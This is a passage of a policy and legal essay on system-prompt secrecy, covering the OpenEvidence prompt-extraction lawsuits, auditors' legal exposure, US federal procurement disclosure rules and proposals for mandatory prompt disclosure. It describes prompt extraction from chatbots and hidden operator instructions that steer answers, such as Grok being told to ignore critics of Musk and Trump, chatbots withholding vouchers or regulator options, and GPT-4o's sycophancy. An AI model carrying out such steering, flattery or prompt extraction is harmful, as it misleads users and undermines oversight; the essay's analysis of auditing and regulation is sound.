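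**Economic value.** OpenEvidence called its prompt one of its "crown jewels" and the result of years of investment and experiment. In Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025), however, James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell University, described such prompts as "a really thin layer of instructions to customize an existing model". Pathway pointed out that Anthropic publishes its prompts.

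Other coding assistants have reused much of Cline's prompt, so some prompts are clearly useful to rivals. But Cline's prompt is public, and the act protects only value that comes from secrecy. OpenEvidence never told the court, even under seal, what its prompt contained that competitors lacked. Pathway argued that this omission was enough to defeat the claim.

A steering instruction does not clearly fit the definition. The voucher instruction saves the airline money because passengers don't know about it, but it contains nothing a rival airline could not have thought of itself. A court might well hesitate to use a law about unfair competition to keep customers uninformed.

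The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) asked whether confidential details can still be a trade secret if a model freely outputs them. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026*, a guide for lawyers, discusses a comparison with ordinary software. A company can sell a program and keep its source code secret because the code is hard to reconstruct from the finished product. Getting a chatbot to recite its prompt may be much easier, as Zoppi Serpa and colleagues' tests suggest. Camilla Hrdy, a law professor at Rutgers University, told Bloomberg Law that a ban on reverse engineering does not make a publicly released AI harder to question.

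Whether extracting a prompt is lawful probably depends on how hard the product makes it. If dozens of attempts on OpenEvidence's chatbot failed, as Pathway maintained, that supports OpenEvidence's claim that the prompt was secret, but it also means Pathway never acquired it. If Pathway got the prompt within 15 minutes, it did acquire it, but a court could easily conclude that the prompt was never much of a secret. OpenEvidence's case would have been strongest if the prompt had come out only after months of deception, and it did allege that Pathway might have collected the text in fragments over months.

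To show that it took reasonable measures to protect the prompt, OpenEvidence said that only a handful of employees could see it and that all staff signed confidentiality agreements. The company also said it encrypted its code, banned suspicious accounts and trained the model to resist extraction. These measures would probably be enough for an ordinary business secret. But Chambers points out that the company could not store the prompt out of reach, because the chatbot needed it to work.

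The law requires only reasonable protective measures. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, expects that courts will eventually find that a company did enough even though someone clever got around its defences. OWASP advises companies to assume that a system prompt will leak, which counts against a company that relies only on telling the model to keep it secret. A separate filter that blocks answers containing the prompt would be better evidence that the company tried to protect it.

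The alleged use of somebody else's NPI helped OpenEvidence argue that the prompt was obtained by improper means, because it looks like misrepresentation. Without that allegation, which most operators would not be able to make, the claim would have been much weaker. The intellectual property lawyer Fabio Marino told Bloomberg Law that a person with legitimate access who merely asks the right questions could argue that there was no misappropriation. Grimmelmann called the practice a widespread form of reverse engineering.

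What counts as improper can also change over time. Goldman cited a 1970 case in which a federal appeals court found that photographing a chemical company's construction site from the air might be improper, though anyone can now look at such a site on Google Earth.

Pathway's simplest defence was that the act does not punish a failed attempt. A court can forbid threatened misappropriation, which OpenEvidence also alleged, but it can award damages only if someone actually took, disclosed or used a secret. Suspicion about a rival's rapid progress is unlikely to be enough to show this. In June 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed xAI's trade-secret suit against OpenAI over the hiring of former employees, because xAI had not sufficiently alleged misappropriation (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*).

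### How the litigation ended

In August 2025 Doximity, an online network for US medical professionals, announced that it had bought Pathway for $63 million (Doximity, 2025). OpenEvidence had sued Doximity in June over similar conduct. On 23 October OpenEvidence withdrew the Pathway suit but kept the right to bring the claims again, which it planned to do in the Doximity case (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025).

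Six days later OpenEvidence added Pathway to the Doximity case and dropped its trade-secret claim. Doximity's *Commitments and Contingencies*, a section of its annual report, lists the remaining claims as computer access, breach of contract, unjust enrichment and trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's property). None concerned circumvention. On 22 January 2026 the court dismissed the trespass claim and let the other three proceed. Those claims could succeed if OpenEvidence proved its allegations, but the court did not find that anyone had broken the law.

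The companies then settled, as Hughes (2026) reported on 20 October in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*. OpenEvidence had agreed a year earlier to settle a third suit, against Veracity Health, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025).

No court in these cases decided whether a system prompt can be a trade secret, so companies that cite trade secrecy against disclosure laws cannot cite a ruling from them. OpenEvidence may have dropped the claim because it thought the claim was weak. It may also have wanted to avoid describing its prompt to a competitor's lawyers.

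### Competitors, auditors and readers of public text

A competitor is the easiest party to sue for extracting a prompt. It has an obvious commercial motive, and if it uses the prompt in its own product, the operator can try to claim lost sales or a share of the competitor's profits.

An auditor who extracts a prompt to find out whether a chatbot misleads its customers may break the same terms of use, and a good purpose is not generally a defence to breach of contract. She is safer if she registers truthfully and uses an ordinary account. The operator would also find it harder to prove a financial loss. But unlike a competitor, she probably wants to publish what she finds. If a court decided that the prompt was a trade secret that she had obtained improperly, publishing it could make the damage much greater.

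Researchers who only analyse text that is already public face much less risk. Lin and colleagues took their prompts from GitHub collections, as did *Configuration, Not Conscience*, so they did not have to get past any operator's access controls. Trade-secret law can reach people who use information they know someone else obtained improperly, but an operator would struggle to show that a text thousands of people have copied is still secret. In 2004 a California appeals court overturned an order against posting a DVD-decryption program online, because the program had already spread so widely that it had probably lost its secrecy.

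Copyright could still be a problem, since a prompt is a text that somebody wrote. Quoting passages to analyse them is likely to be fair use in the United States. Reposting a whole prompt, as the collections do, is riskier.

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by testing models with prompts they wrote themselves, as Zoppi Serpa and colleagues did, but they can't learn what instructions operators give their chatbots that way.

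### Protection for good-faith researchers

Protections in the United States are narrow. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act over good-faith security research. The policy does not stop a company from suing. It also defines the research as work on security flaws, and an instruction to keep customers away from a regulator is not obviously a security flaw.

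The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or a US government official solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An auditor could rely on this protection to take a suspicious prompt to a state attorney general, but not to publish it or send it to a foreign regulator.

In 2024, researchers asked the Copyright Office to exempt AI research from the ban on circumvention. Pathway Medical quotes the Office's finding that the ban "does not inhibit" the proposed research to the extent that it involves adversarial prompting, meaning inputs designed to get past a model's safeguards. Pathway takes this to mean that such prompts are not circumvention. That reading is helpful to auditors, but it is a litigant's interpretation of an administrative report, which courts do not have to follow. The finding also does not affect claims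 based on contracts, trade secrets or computer access.

Some companies promise not to sue people who report security flaws under their rules, and some pay for the reports. These programmes were not designed for audits of steering. Google's 2023 criteria for AI bug reports, for example, covered an extracted prompt only if it contained sensitive information. Such programmes also usually expect researchers to report privately and wait before publishing. An operator could delete a steering instruction during the wait, so an auditor would need to save a dated copy before reporting it.

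In March 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed broader protection for researchers who test AI systems in good faith and follow disclosure rules. It asked major AI developers for two commitments. A legal safe harbour would be a promise not to sue. A technical one would protect researchers from account suspensions, which can end a project without a lawsuit.

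A voluntary promise not to sue auditors binds only the company that makes it. If OpenAI made one, a bank that ran its chatbot on an OpenAI model could still enforce its own terms of use. The public collections contain few prompts from banks, insurers and airlines, so an auditor who wanted them would probably have to extract them. A law could protect auditors from these companies too, but it would have to cover contract and trade-secret claims as well as hacking claims, and extend to research on misleading or politically slanted instructions.

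## The US rule on disclosing instructions to federal buyers

A large enough customer can demand a chatbot's instructions as a condition of purchase, so it doesn't have to extract them. The US government is such a customer, and in 2025 it began to set conditions on the language models it buys.

In *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order signed on 23 July 2025, President Trump directed federal agencies to buy only models developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, calls for accurate and objective answers that acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs, unless the user asked for those judgments or can readily find them. This exception means that a vendor can in principle sell the government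 a slanted model if the vendor discloses the slant.

### Whether a vendor must hand over its prompt

The order doesn't require vendors to disclose their system prompts. Trump told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies spend money, to let vendors show openness through "disclosure of the LLM's system prompt, specifications, evaluations, or other relevant documentation". A company could therefore keep its prompt private and instead supply a document like OpenAI's Model Spec or the results of its own tests for political bias.

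OMB's director, Russell Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, gave agencies detailed guidance on 11 December. Agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for four things:

- an acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may do with the product;
- a model, system or data card, which summarises training, known risks and test scores;
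- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides;
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles, which can be an ordinary email inbox.

The system prompt is on a separate, optional list for agencies that decide they need to know more. That list also covers training that affects accuracy, the content a vendor's filters block, and the results of its bias tests. Vought was particularly interested in a prompt's instructions for when reliable information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation. He added that agencies may need extra documents for chatbots that serve the public.

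The order let the vendor choose what evidence to provide, but Vought largely gave that choice to the agency. A vendor has to disclose its system prompt only if the agency makes that a condition of the contract. The vendor might object that the order allowed other ways to comply, and Vought didn't settle that question in his memo.

Some accounts make the duty sound broader than it is. The title of a law firm's note, Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025), is accurate about the four compulsory items, but a reader could easily assume that the requirement includes the prompt. Vought was instructing agencies, and bias tests are on the optional list, but the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reported that he was directing vendors to "measure and disclose political bias".

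Neither document sets a fine. Vought told agencies to make the relevant requirements "material to eligibility and payment", so that they can terminate the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The order gives the vendor a reasonable time to fix the problem first, and makes the vendor pay the cost of taking the model out of service if the agency then ends the contract. A vendor that knowingly supplied a false prompt could owe much more under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from contractors who lie about something material to payment.

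The rules are not mandatory for national security systems, although Vought encouraged the agencies that run them to comply where practicable. His memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

### What an agency would have learned about Grok

In February 2025, an xAI employee instructed Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. The table shows what a federal agency could have received under Vought's guidance if these rules had been in force then and the agency had bought Grok shortly before the change.

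| Item | Must the agency ask for it? | Would it have revealed the line? |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | Yes | No, because it covers customers' conduct |
| Model, system or data card | Yes | Almost certainly not, because it summarises the model and its tests |
| Tutorials and guides | Yes | No |
| Channel for reporting bad answers | Yes | Only after a user had noticed something |
| System prompt | No | Only if the copy was recent and included text added during searches |
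| Vendor's bias tests | No | Only if xAI had repeated them after the change, with a suitable question |

The agency would have learned nothing about the line from the compulsory documents alone. Asking for the prompt would have improved its chances, but a copy supplied when the contract was signed would not have contained an instruction written later. Vought suggested that agencies consider requiring updated disclosures when a vendor adds new features or components, but a one-line edit to a prompt isn't clearly either.

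Even an up-to-date copy of the fixed prompt might have lacked the line, which Grok reportedly received along with search results. The agency would have needed to ask for every instruction the model could receive, including text the software adds only in some conversations.

Agencies have a harder time learning a model's instructions when they buy it through another company. Vought's optional list includes any system prompt or filter that a reseller has added to someone else's model. But a reseller can disclose only what it knows, and OpenAI reserves the right to insert system messages that outside developers cannot see. Vought acknowledged that what an agency can learn from a reseller depends on whether the original developer is willing to cooperate.

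Users discovered the line because Grok displayed its reasoning. A requirement to show how a model reached its answer might therefore have helped the agency more than any of the documents in the table.

### The contract clause of 2026

Vought gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. By then, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies use, had drafted a standard clause for AI products. GSA's draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required a summary of a model's intermediate steps, such as how it searched and which sources it used. It also required vendors to provide existing documents on request, including any on known biases arising from "commercial, political, or personal considerations".

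GSA did not ask for the vendor's system prompt by name, but an agency could have argued that the prompt fell under the system's "logic, and operational parameters", which vendors also had to document. The draft mentions only the system prompts that the government itself submits, and it treats them as government data.

The draft also changed the neutrality principle. GSA copied the ban on encoding partisan judgments but dropped the exception for judgments that users can readily find. A vendor that disclosed a partisan instruction would therefore still have broken its contract.

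In June GSA issued a second draft, which was even stricter on this point. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, the March draft would have required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that a system followed the principles, while the June draft would require them to ensure it. But Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* noted that the new draft protected trade secrets and capped vendors' liability.

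Companies objected in more than 75 comments. A contractors' association, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, said companies supplying other firms' models cannot generally "guarantee model neutrality" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). BSA, a software industry group, complained of "infeasible implementation of the unbiased AI principles".

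GSA relaxed much of this in the final clause, which it released in late September. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, found that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" had mostly disappeared, along with the ban on partisan judgments. Vendors must now make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively and acknowledge uncertainty. They must still provide documents and testing methods related to the principles on request, even though GSA has deleted the list of principles.

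The other terms give agencies more control over a product once they have bought it:

- The government can run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content".
- It can suspend use of the model at any time.
- The vendor has seven days to report a material change that materially increases bias or makes answers less truthful.
- If the government ends a contract for cause, the vendor's share of the decommissioning costs is at most 25% of the affected order. On a $2 million order, that would be $500,000.

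The seven-day notice might not have helped the agency that bought Grok. If reviewers missed the employee's change, as xAI said, nobody would have known to send a notice. xAI also removed the line soon after users found it, possibly before a notice was due. Government tests would have been more likely to catch the change if they included a question about misinformation. Tests that looked only for unsolicited ideological content could have missed it, because the line kept certain sources out of Grok's answers.

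The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), GSA planned to add it on 6 November to the Multiple Award Schedule, its main set of long-term contracts for commercial products. The clause applies when the government buys a product with a language model as a material feature and government data passes through the model. GSA issued it as a temporary departure from its regulations and has not yet completed formal rulemaking, so the wording could change again.

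Trump ordered agencies to require in their contracts that models comply with both principles, but GSA's final clause keeps a softened version of the first and very little of the second. An agency that wanted to follow the order literally would probably have to add its own terms. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the cuts and said they "reflect how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

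### What a federal buyer can do that outsiders can't

The case for the rule is that a buyer should be able to inspect what it pays for. If an agency uses a chatbot to tell people about their benefits, a hidden instruction not to mention appeals could cost some of them money. Journalists and researchers would have to find that instruction by luck or by extracting it from the chatbot. Under the rule, the agency can ask for the chatbot's instructions, get a dated copy, and end the contract if the vendor refuses to fix them.

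An agency also has less reason to worry about a vendor's terms of use, which were a serious risk for anyone probing OpenEvidence's chatbot. GSA's clause overrides conflicting terms, so a vendor's standard ban on automated testing could not block the tests the clause allows. If the agency has the prompt too, it can ask the vendor to run the model with and without a suspicious line and compare the answers.

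The order applies only to what companies offer federal agencies. Trump wrote that the federal government should be reluctant to regulate how AI models work "in the private marketplace". A vendor that considers its system prompt too valuable to show to officials can decline to sell to agencies that ask for it.

Agencies get these advantages only if they ask, and the rule doesn't require them to. In Lawfare, Merve Hickok (2026) criticised OMB for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The problem with existing contracts should shrink over time, because Vought told agencies to update them before extending them. GSA's right to run its own tests partly addresses the problem of self-evaluation, but only for purchases that its clause covers.

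### Neutrality and political pressure

Neither Trump nor Vought defined neutrality precisely enough for a vendor to know in advance whether its prompt would comply. The order's only example of an ideological dogma is "DEI", or diversity, equity and inclusion. Vought omitted it when he restated the principle, and GSA restored it in its March draft.

The order counts incorporating concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of DEI. Social scientists study both, so a chatbot that accurately summarised their research could satisfy the truth-seeking principle and still draw a complaint about neutrality.

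The order's three examples of bad behaviour all concern left-wing excesses, such as an image generator that changed the race of the Founding Fathers. Trump signed the order about two weeks after Grok's "MechaHitler" posts, but they are not among the examples. The principle as written would also seem to forbid the February line about Musk and Trump, since that line was a hidden judgment in favour of two political figures. But an official enforcing the principle would have had to object to an instruction that protected the president.

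Trump's remarks add to the suspicion that agencies will enforce the rule one-sidedly. According to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), he said at the signing that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models" and urged all American companies to reject "poisonous Marxism".

Disclosing a prompt makes this sort of pressure easier to apply. An official who has the text can object to a particular sentence, and the vendor can delete it in minutes. A vendor with a large contract at stake might well agree. If it uses the same instructions in its public product, the edit would also affect that product's users, who would not know that an official had asked for it.

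Critics still see this danger in GSA's final clause. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will she did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant and feared it could become a pretext for rejecting companies. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, thought the clause left officials "a little bit of room" to coerce a vendor, but much less than the earlier drafts.

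A court might have to settle what these terms mean. The order gives nobody a right to sue the government for failing to follow it, so a challenge would need another basis. Palantir, which sells data software to the government, suggested one in its comments on the June draft, arguing that GSA has no independent authority to issue a government-wide rule. A vendor that lost a contract could also dispute the termination, and judges would then have to decide what counts as a reasonable effort to be objective.

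### Who sees the documents

Under Vought's guidance, the agency receives the documents but doesn't have to publish them. This fits poorly with the order's exception for judgments that are readily accessible to "the end user", who might be a clerk using the chatbot at work or a citizen asking it about a tax refund. If the prompt contained a partisan instruction, disclosing it to a purchasing official would not by itself make it accessible to either of them.

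Large developers already publish most of the required items, including use policies and model cards, so agencies may learn little from them that the public doesn't know. The system prompt would be more revealing, but GSA's March draft barred the government from disclosing a vendor's confidential documents unless the law specifically required it. A journalist could request a copy under the Freedom of Information Act, but the act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and a vendor would probably argue that this exemption covers its prompt.

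## Proposals to require disclosure from all widely used products

A federal agency can require disclosure of a chatbot's instructions as a condition of purchase, but the public sees only what an operator chooses to publish. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, compared eight leading developers and found that Anthropic and xAI published the system prompts for their main chatbots. For OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, the institute recorded "No transparency on system prompts for frontier systems."

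Anthropic was still publishing its prompts a year later. It posted the one for Claude Fable 5.2 on the day the model was released in November 2026, though it continues to leave out tool descriptions. The institute credited xAI with releasing Grok's prompts "regularly", but xAI stopped updating them around the time of the comparison and did not resume for at least six months.

OpenAI, Google and Meta do not seem to have followed Anthropic in publishing their chat prompts. Willison said in April 2026 that only Anthropic did so, though he may not have been thinking of the Chinese companies. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave but doesn't give the wording of ChatGPT's instructions.

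The institute's list of xAI's files includes an unusual item, the text that xAI inserts before outside developers' instructions when they use Grok through its developer interface. OpenAI hides its equivalent from developers, but xAI's example shows that a company can publish this text and still sell access to its model.

### What existing law requires

The European Union comes closest to a general duty to disclose. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them but does not mention system prompts. A code of practice that developers can sign to show that they comply does mention them. Chan (2026) explains in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* that signatories promise to describe how they intend a model to behave, including its principles, how it should rank conflicting instructions, the topics it should refuse, and "the system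 prompt". They send this description to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, not to the public.

This promise covers only models with "systemic risk", a class that includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies to the providers of these models and not to "AI systems", the products built on them. Since one model can run under many prompts, it isn't obvious which prompt a company has to hand over.

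Chan argues that the company must supply the prompts for all its own products that use the model, because otherwise officials could not judge the risks. For example, xAI's chat prompt told Grok 4 to take a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" on some political questions, but the prompt for its developer interface left this instruction out. The argument is persuasive, though it is one researcher's reading and not a ruling. Chan thinks the code probably does not cover the prompts of outside companies that build on the model, such as a bank or airline.

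Signing the code is also voluntary. Companies can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, including by requesting information. The *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that officials who receive a company's documentation must protect its trade secrets.

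The main American state laws on advanced AI don't require companies to disclose prompts to anyone. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Both laws address catastrophic risks. A developer might mention its system prompt in a framework as a safeguard, but the framework would not cover an instruction to ignore criticism of Musk.

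Twelve states have passed laws addressing everyday harms from companion chatbots, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026). The laws commonly require operators to tell people that they are talking to an AI, protect minors, respond to crises, and not misrepresent a chatbot as a licensed professional. California has since added a documented risk assessment and a published child safety policy, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado*. An operator might well put its crisis procedure in a system prompt, but none of these common duties requires it to disclose the prompt.

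In March 2026 a bipartisan group of three members of Congress introduced the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*. It would direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to write disclosure rules for companies whose models have more than 10 million monthly users or meet other size or risk criteria. Companies would have to disclose information including training data, test results, an overview of past edits to the model, and their efforts to align it with a specification of intended behaviour. System prompts are not on the list. Don Beyer, the lead sponsor, told Bloomberg Government that he did not want companies "giving away their secret sauce" (*AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*, 2026). The bill does not appear to have become law.

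### Publication, confidential review or a dated record

Proposals for a broader duty differ mainly in who would read the instructions. *AI Transparency* (2026), a brief from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, favours disclosure to the public. It asks Congress to make the largest developers publish a "system specification" covering a model's intended values, its policies on different kinds of content, its known limitations and the later training that shaped its answers. The institute also wants developers to publish their test results. It identifies system prompts as a way to "nudge political framing", but doesn't include their text in its list of proposed disclosures.

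The institute expects that customers will leave companies whose values they dislike, and that plaintiffs will use the disclosures in court. Some critics of disclosure see the lawsuits as a drawback. Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, a center-right think tank, told Bloomberg Government that Beyer's bill seemed designed to "create further avenues for litigation".

Lin and colleagues prefer confidential review. Before releasing a product, operators would submit their prompts to independent auditors, who would check them for manipulation, conflicts of interest, missing safeguards and unfairness. A prompt that passed could receive a public certificate, while an operator whose prompt failed would get a detailed report and advice on what to fix. Users would learn whether a product had passed, but attackers and competitors would not see the prompt.

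A third approach is a dated record that regulators can inspect on request. Neumann and colleagues recommend that organisations log every change to a prompt, along with its reason, expected effect, author and approver. They leave open how much each audience should see, so a law could make the full log available to regulators and a summary available to users.

The table shows how each approach would probably have worked in three earlier cases if the companies had complied honestly.

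| Approach | WhatsApp's line about regulators | Grok's February 2025 line | GPT-4o's flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published specification and test results | Probably missed | Missed | Possibly caught before release |
| Confidential review before release | Caught if WhatsApp submitted its help pages | Missed | Missed |
| Dated record for regulators | Found only if a regulator asked | Author and approver identified afterwards | Prompt ruled out as the new cause |

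A specification of a model's general values probably wouldn't mention what one support chatbot should tell people who have lost their phones. Publishing every instruction word for word, which is more than the America First Policy Institute asks for, would have exposed WhatsApp's instruction immediately. WhatsApp might never have written it if its lawyers had known that the Irish regulator would be able to read it.

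Confidential auditors would have needed both the help pages and a reason to object to the line. Lin and colleagues want auditors to look for conflicts of interest, but none of AISPA's eight dimensions specifically covers them, so the auditors would have had to count the line as a fault in user agency or truthfulness. A dated record would have gone unread until a regulator became suspicious, but it would have answered questions that are still open, such as when WhatsApp wrote the line and whether the chatbot still received it after the leak.

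Grok's February line is a harder case because, by xAI's account, an employee added it to a running product without permission. It would not have appeared in an official statement of Grok's values or in a prompt that auditors had approved earlier. Publishing every edit automatically could have revealed it within minutes, but users found it quickly anyway. A record of who wrote and approved the line would have been more useful. Only Babuschkin's account supports the claim that Musk was not involved, and such a record could have confirmed or contradicted that claim.

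The America First Policy Institute's proposal works best for GPT-4o because it includes results from tests for sycophancy. The tests OpenAI used to decide on the April 2025 release did not include one for sycophancy, and a duty to publish a result would have forced the company to run one. Auditors who read only the prompt might have objected to "Try to match the user's vibe" and missed the change in training. A dated record of the prompt would at least have shown that this line was older than the sycophancy, which might have kept outside observers from blaming it.

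### What users say they want

Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 people, explaining what system prompts do, showing them real examples from Anthropic and xAI, and asking what they would like to see and change. Of the participants, 89% wanted some transparency, counting both the 68% who definitely wanted it and the 21% who said it depended on the situation, for example on whether they were asking for medical, legal or financial advice.

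Support for seeing the complete prompt was much lower, at 27%, though it was still the most popular form of disclosure. A summary came next, at 23%. These figures seem to be shares of choices, since people could ask for different information at different moments, such as a summary when starting a chat and the full text in the settings menu. The study's overview, however, describes them as shares of participants.

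About 73% of participants accepted that publishing prompts could create security risks, 57% that people could misuse them, and 40% that they could be used as political weapons, but most still wanted transparency. Although 79% wanted some influence over the instructions, only 8% wanted to edit them freely. More preferred to set preferences or choose from ready-made options.

The sample was small, and its members spoke English and used AI often, with 44% using it at least daily. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about six percentage points on the 89% figure. The survey also measured what people said they wanted without having to give anything up for it, not whether they would open a prompt if a company published it. Lin and colleagues overstate one result when they write that over 70% called trust "the central reason" for wanting transparency. Participants could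 tick as many of ten reasons as they liked, and they chose about five on average.

The survey is reasonable evidence that people who learn about hidden instructions don't want them kept completely secret. It gives little support to any particular law, especially since a short summary would satisfy many participants.

### Objections and replies

Participants found security the most convincing objection. Someone who can read a chatbot's safety rules can look for gaps in them. But many prompts leak anyway, and Anthropic has published Claude's since 2024. Safety rules and defences against attack also make up a small share of the text in leaked prompts, so an operator could redact the sensitive passages and publish the rest. The objection is stronger for a bank whose prompt lists the signs of fraud it looks for, since few people have tried to extract that prompt and publishing it would give criminals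 information they don't already have.

Companies can also object that their prompts are trade secrets. No court in the OpenEvidence cases decided whether they are. A confidential record largely avoids the problem, because European officials already have to protect secrets in the documents they receive. For public disclosure, a law could distinguish between techniques that make a product work better and instructions about what to tell its customers, such as the airline's voucher line. Despite Beyer's remark about secret sauce, his bill does not list trade secrets as a separate ground for redaction. It allows redactions for security, public safety and compliance with federal law.

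In *AI Model Facts*, Perault worries about what disclosure would cost small companies. The article was published by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. He argues that penalties for mistakes force companies to spend heavily on checking their disclosures, which is much easier for a firm with thousands of lawyers. He proposes a short fact sheet instead, with items such as a model's release date, supported languages and benchmark scores. Only developers of base models would have to publish it.

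That exemption would cover nearly every company that uses someone else's model, including the airline in the example. Perault supports it because such companies can't vouch for training they didn't do, and he says any duty on them should cover only facts they know. An operator does know what it wrote in its own prompt. Copying an existing file is also much less work than writing a risk assessment, although tracking text that changes with every search would take more. Beyer's bill would ease the burden with a template and a three-month grace period for small and new businesses, and a law on prompts could do the same.

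In the United States, a disclosure law must also satisfy the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak. Perault explains that courts mainly uphold compulsory commercial disclosures if they are "purely factual and uncontroversial" and not "unduly burdensome". He cites two California laws that a federal appeals court blocked. One, challenged in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, required companies to assess the risks their services posed to children. The other, challenged in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, required social media companies to report on their content moderation policies, which the court found made them "express a view" on contested subjects.

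A requirement to hand over a prompt is easier to defend than either of those duties, because the company only supplies a copy of text it already uses and doesn't have to form or write a new opinion. But a prompt can contain policies on contested subjects, and a court might find that publishing those is no different from publishing moderation rules. The America First Policy Institute's specification would be more vulnerable, since a company would have to put its values into words for the public. Giving documents only to a regulator doesn't remove the problem, because the *NetChoice* court also applied the First Amendment to confidential reports.

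A more practical worry is that operators would move their instructions to places where the law doesn't apply. The objection is serious because instructions already appear outside the main prompt, as they did in WhatsApp's help pages. A law could cover any text the operator gives the model, wherever it is stored. Training is harder to cover because it leaves no text to disclose. But retraining a model takes longer and costs more than editing a prompt, and many operators rent models that they can retrain only in limited ways or not at all. A duty to disclose prompts would therefore take away the cheapest and quickest method of steering. Regulators would still have to test the models' answers to detect other methods.

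Finally, hardly anyone would read the published prompts. In *Disclosure Dilemmas*, a 2023 essay on the history of disclosure laws, Graham warns that busy consumers may lack the time or interest to use what companies publish. But she also describes how US financial reporting, which began in the 1930s, became useful over decades as accountants, auditors and rating agencies came to depend on it. Prompts could similarly become useful to people who never read them, just as users could learn about Grok's GitHub files from the reporters and programmers who had read them.

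*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes other ways that disclosure can fail. Laws may require information that doesn't serve their stated purpose, regulators may be unable to check it, and companies may comply without changing anything. The study concerns training data, which is extremely difficult to check because nobody can reconstruct a whole dataset by questioning the model. Prompts are easier to check, since outsiders can extract them and run them again. But a law on prompts is just as likely to require information that doesn't serve its purpose. For example, a law meant to reveal political steering would fail if companies could comply by publishing a page of general values.

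### What a workable duty would have to specify

To cover the airline whose chatbot mentions refunds only if a customer asks, a law would have to put the duty to disclose on the airline, which wrote the instruction, and not only on the company that built the model. It would also need a user threshold. Beyer's bill counts a model's users, including those who reach it through other companies, but each product's users would be a better measure here. A threshold of 10 million users a month would exempt many airlines and banks, so a lower one might make sense for businesses that use chatbots to handle refunds, credit or complaints.

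The duty to disclose should cover every instruction the model can receive from the operator or its suppliers. That includes the main prompt, tool descriptions, personas, passages that appear only when a feature is on, and notes attached to search results or help pages. It should exclude users' messages and stored memories, which are private. The airline can't disclose text that the model's developer inserts without telling the airline, so the developer would need to log that text. For text that varies, the record should contain the template and the conditions for including each passage.

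Software should automatically log each change to a system prompt when it goes live. The retired instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts were in use for 16 hours, so weekly copies of the prompt could easily have missed them. Companies can publish the prompts later, as long as they eventually publish every version and not just the latest. If a company tests different instructions on different groups of users, the log should include all of them. A law also has to set how long companies must keep the log. Anthropic has proposed that developers keep copies of their safety frameworks for at least five years, and the same period would be long enough for most complaints about a chatbot.

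Beyer's bill requires a company to identify each redaction and briefly justify it. A law on prompts could also require the company to show the length of each missing passage and give regulators the full text. It should also ban redacting instructions about what users may learn about their rights, prices or options. Otherwise an airline could redact an instruction about vouchers as commercially sensitive and publish the rest of the prompt.

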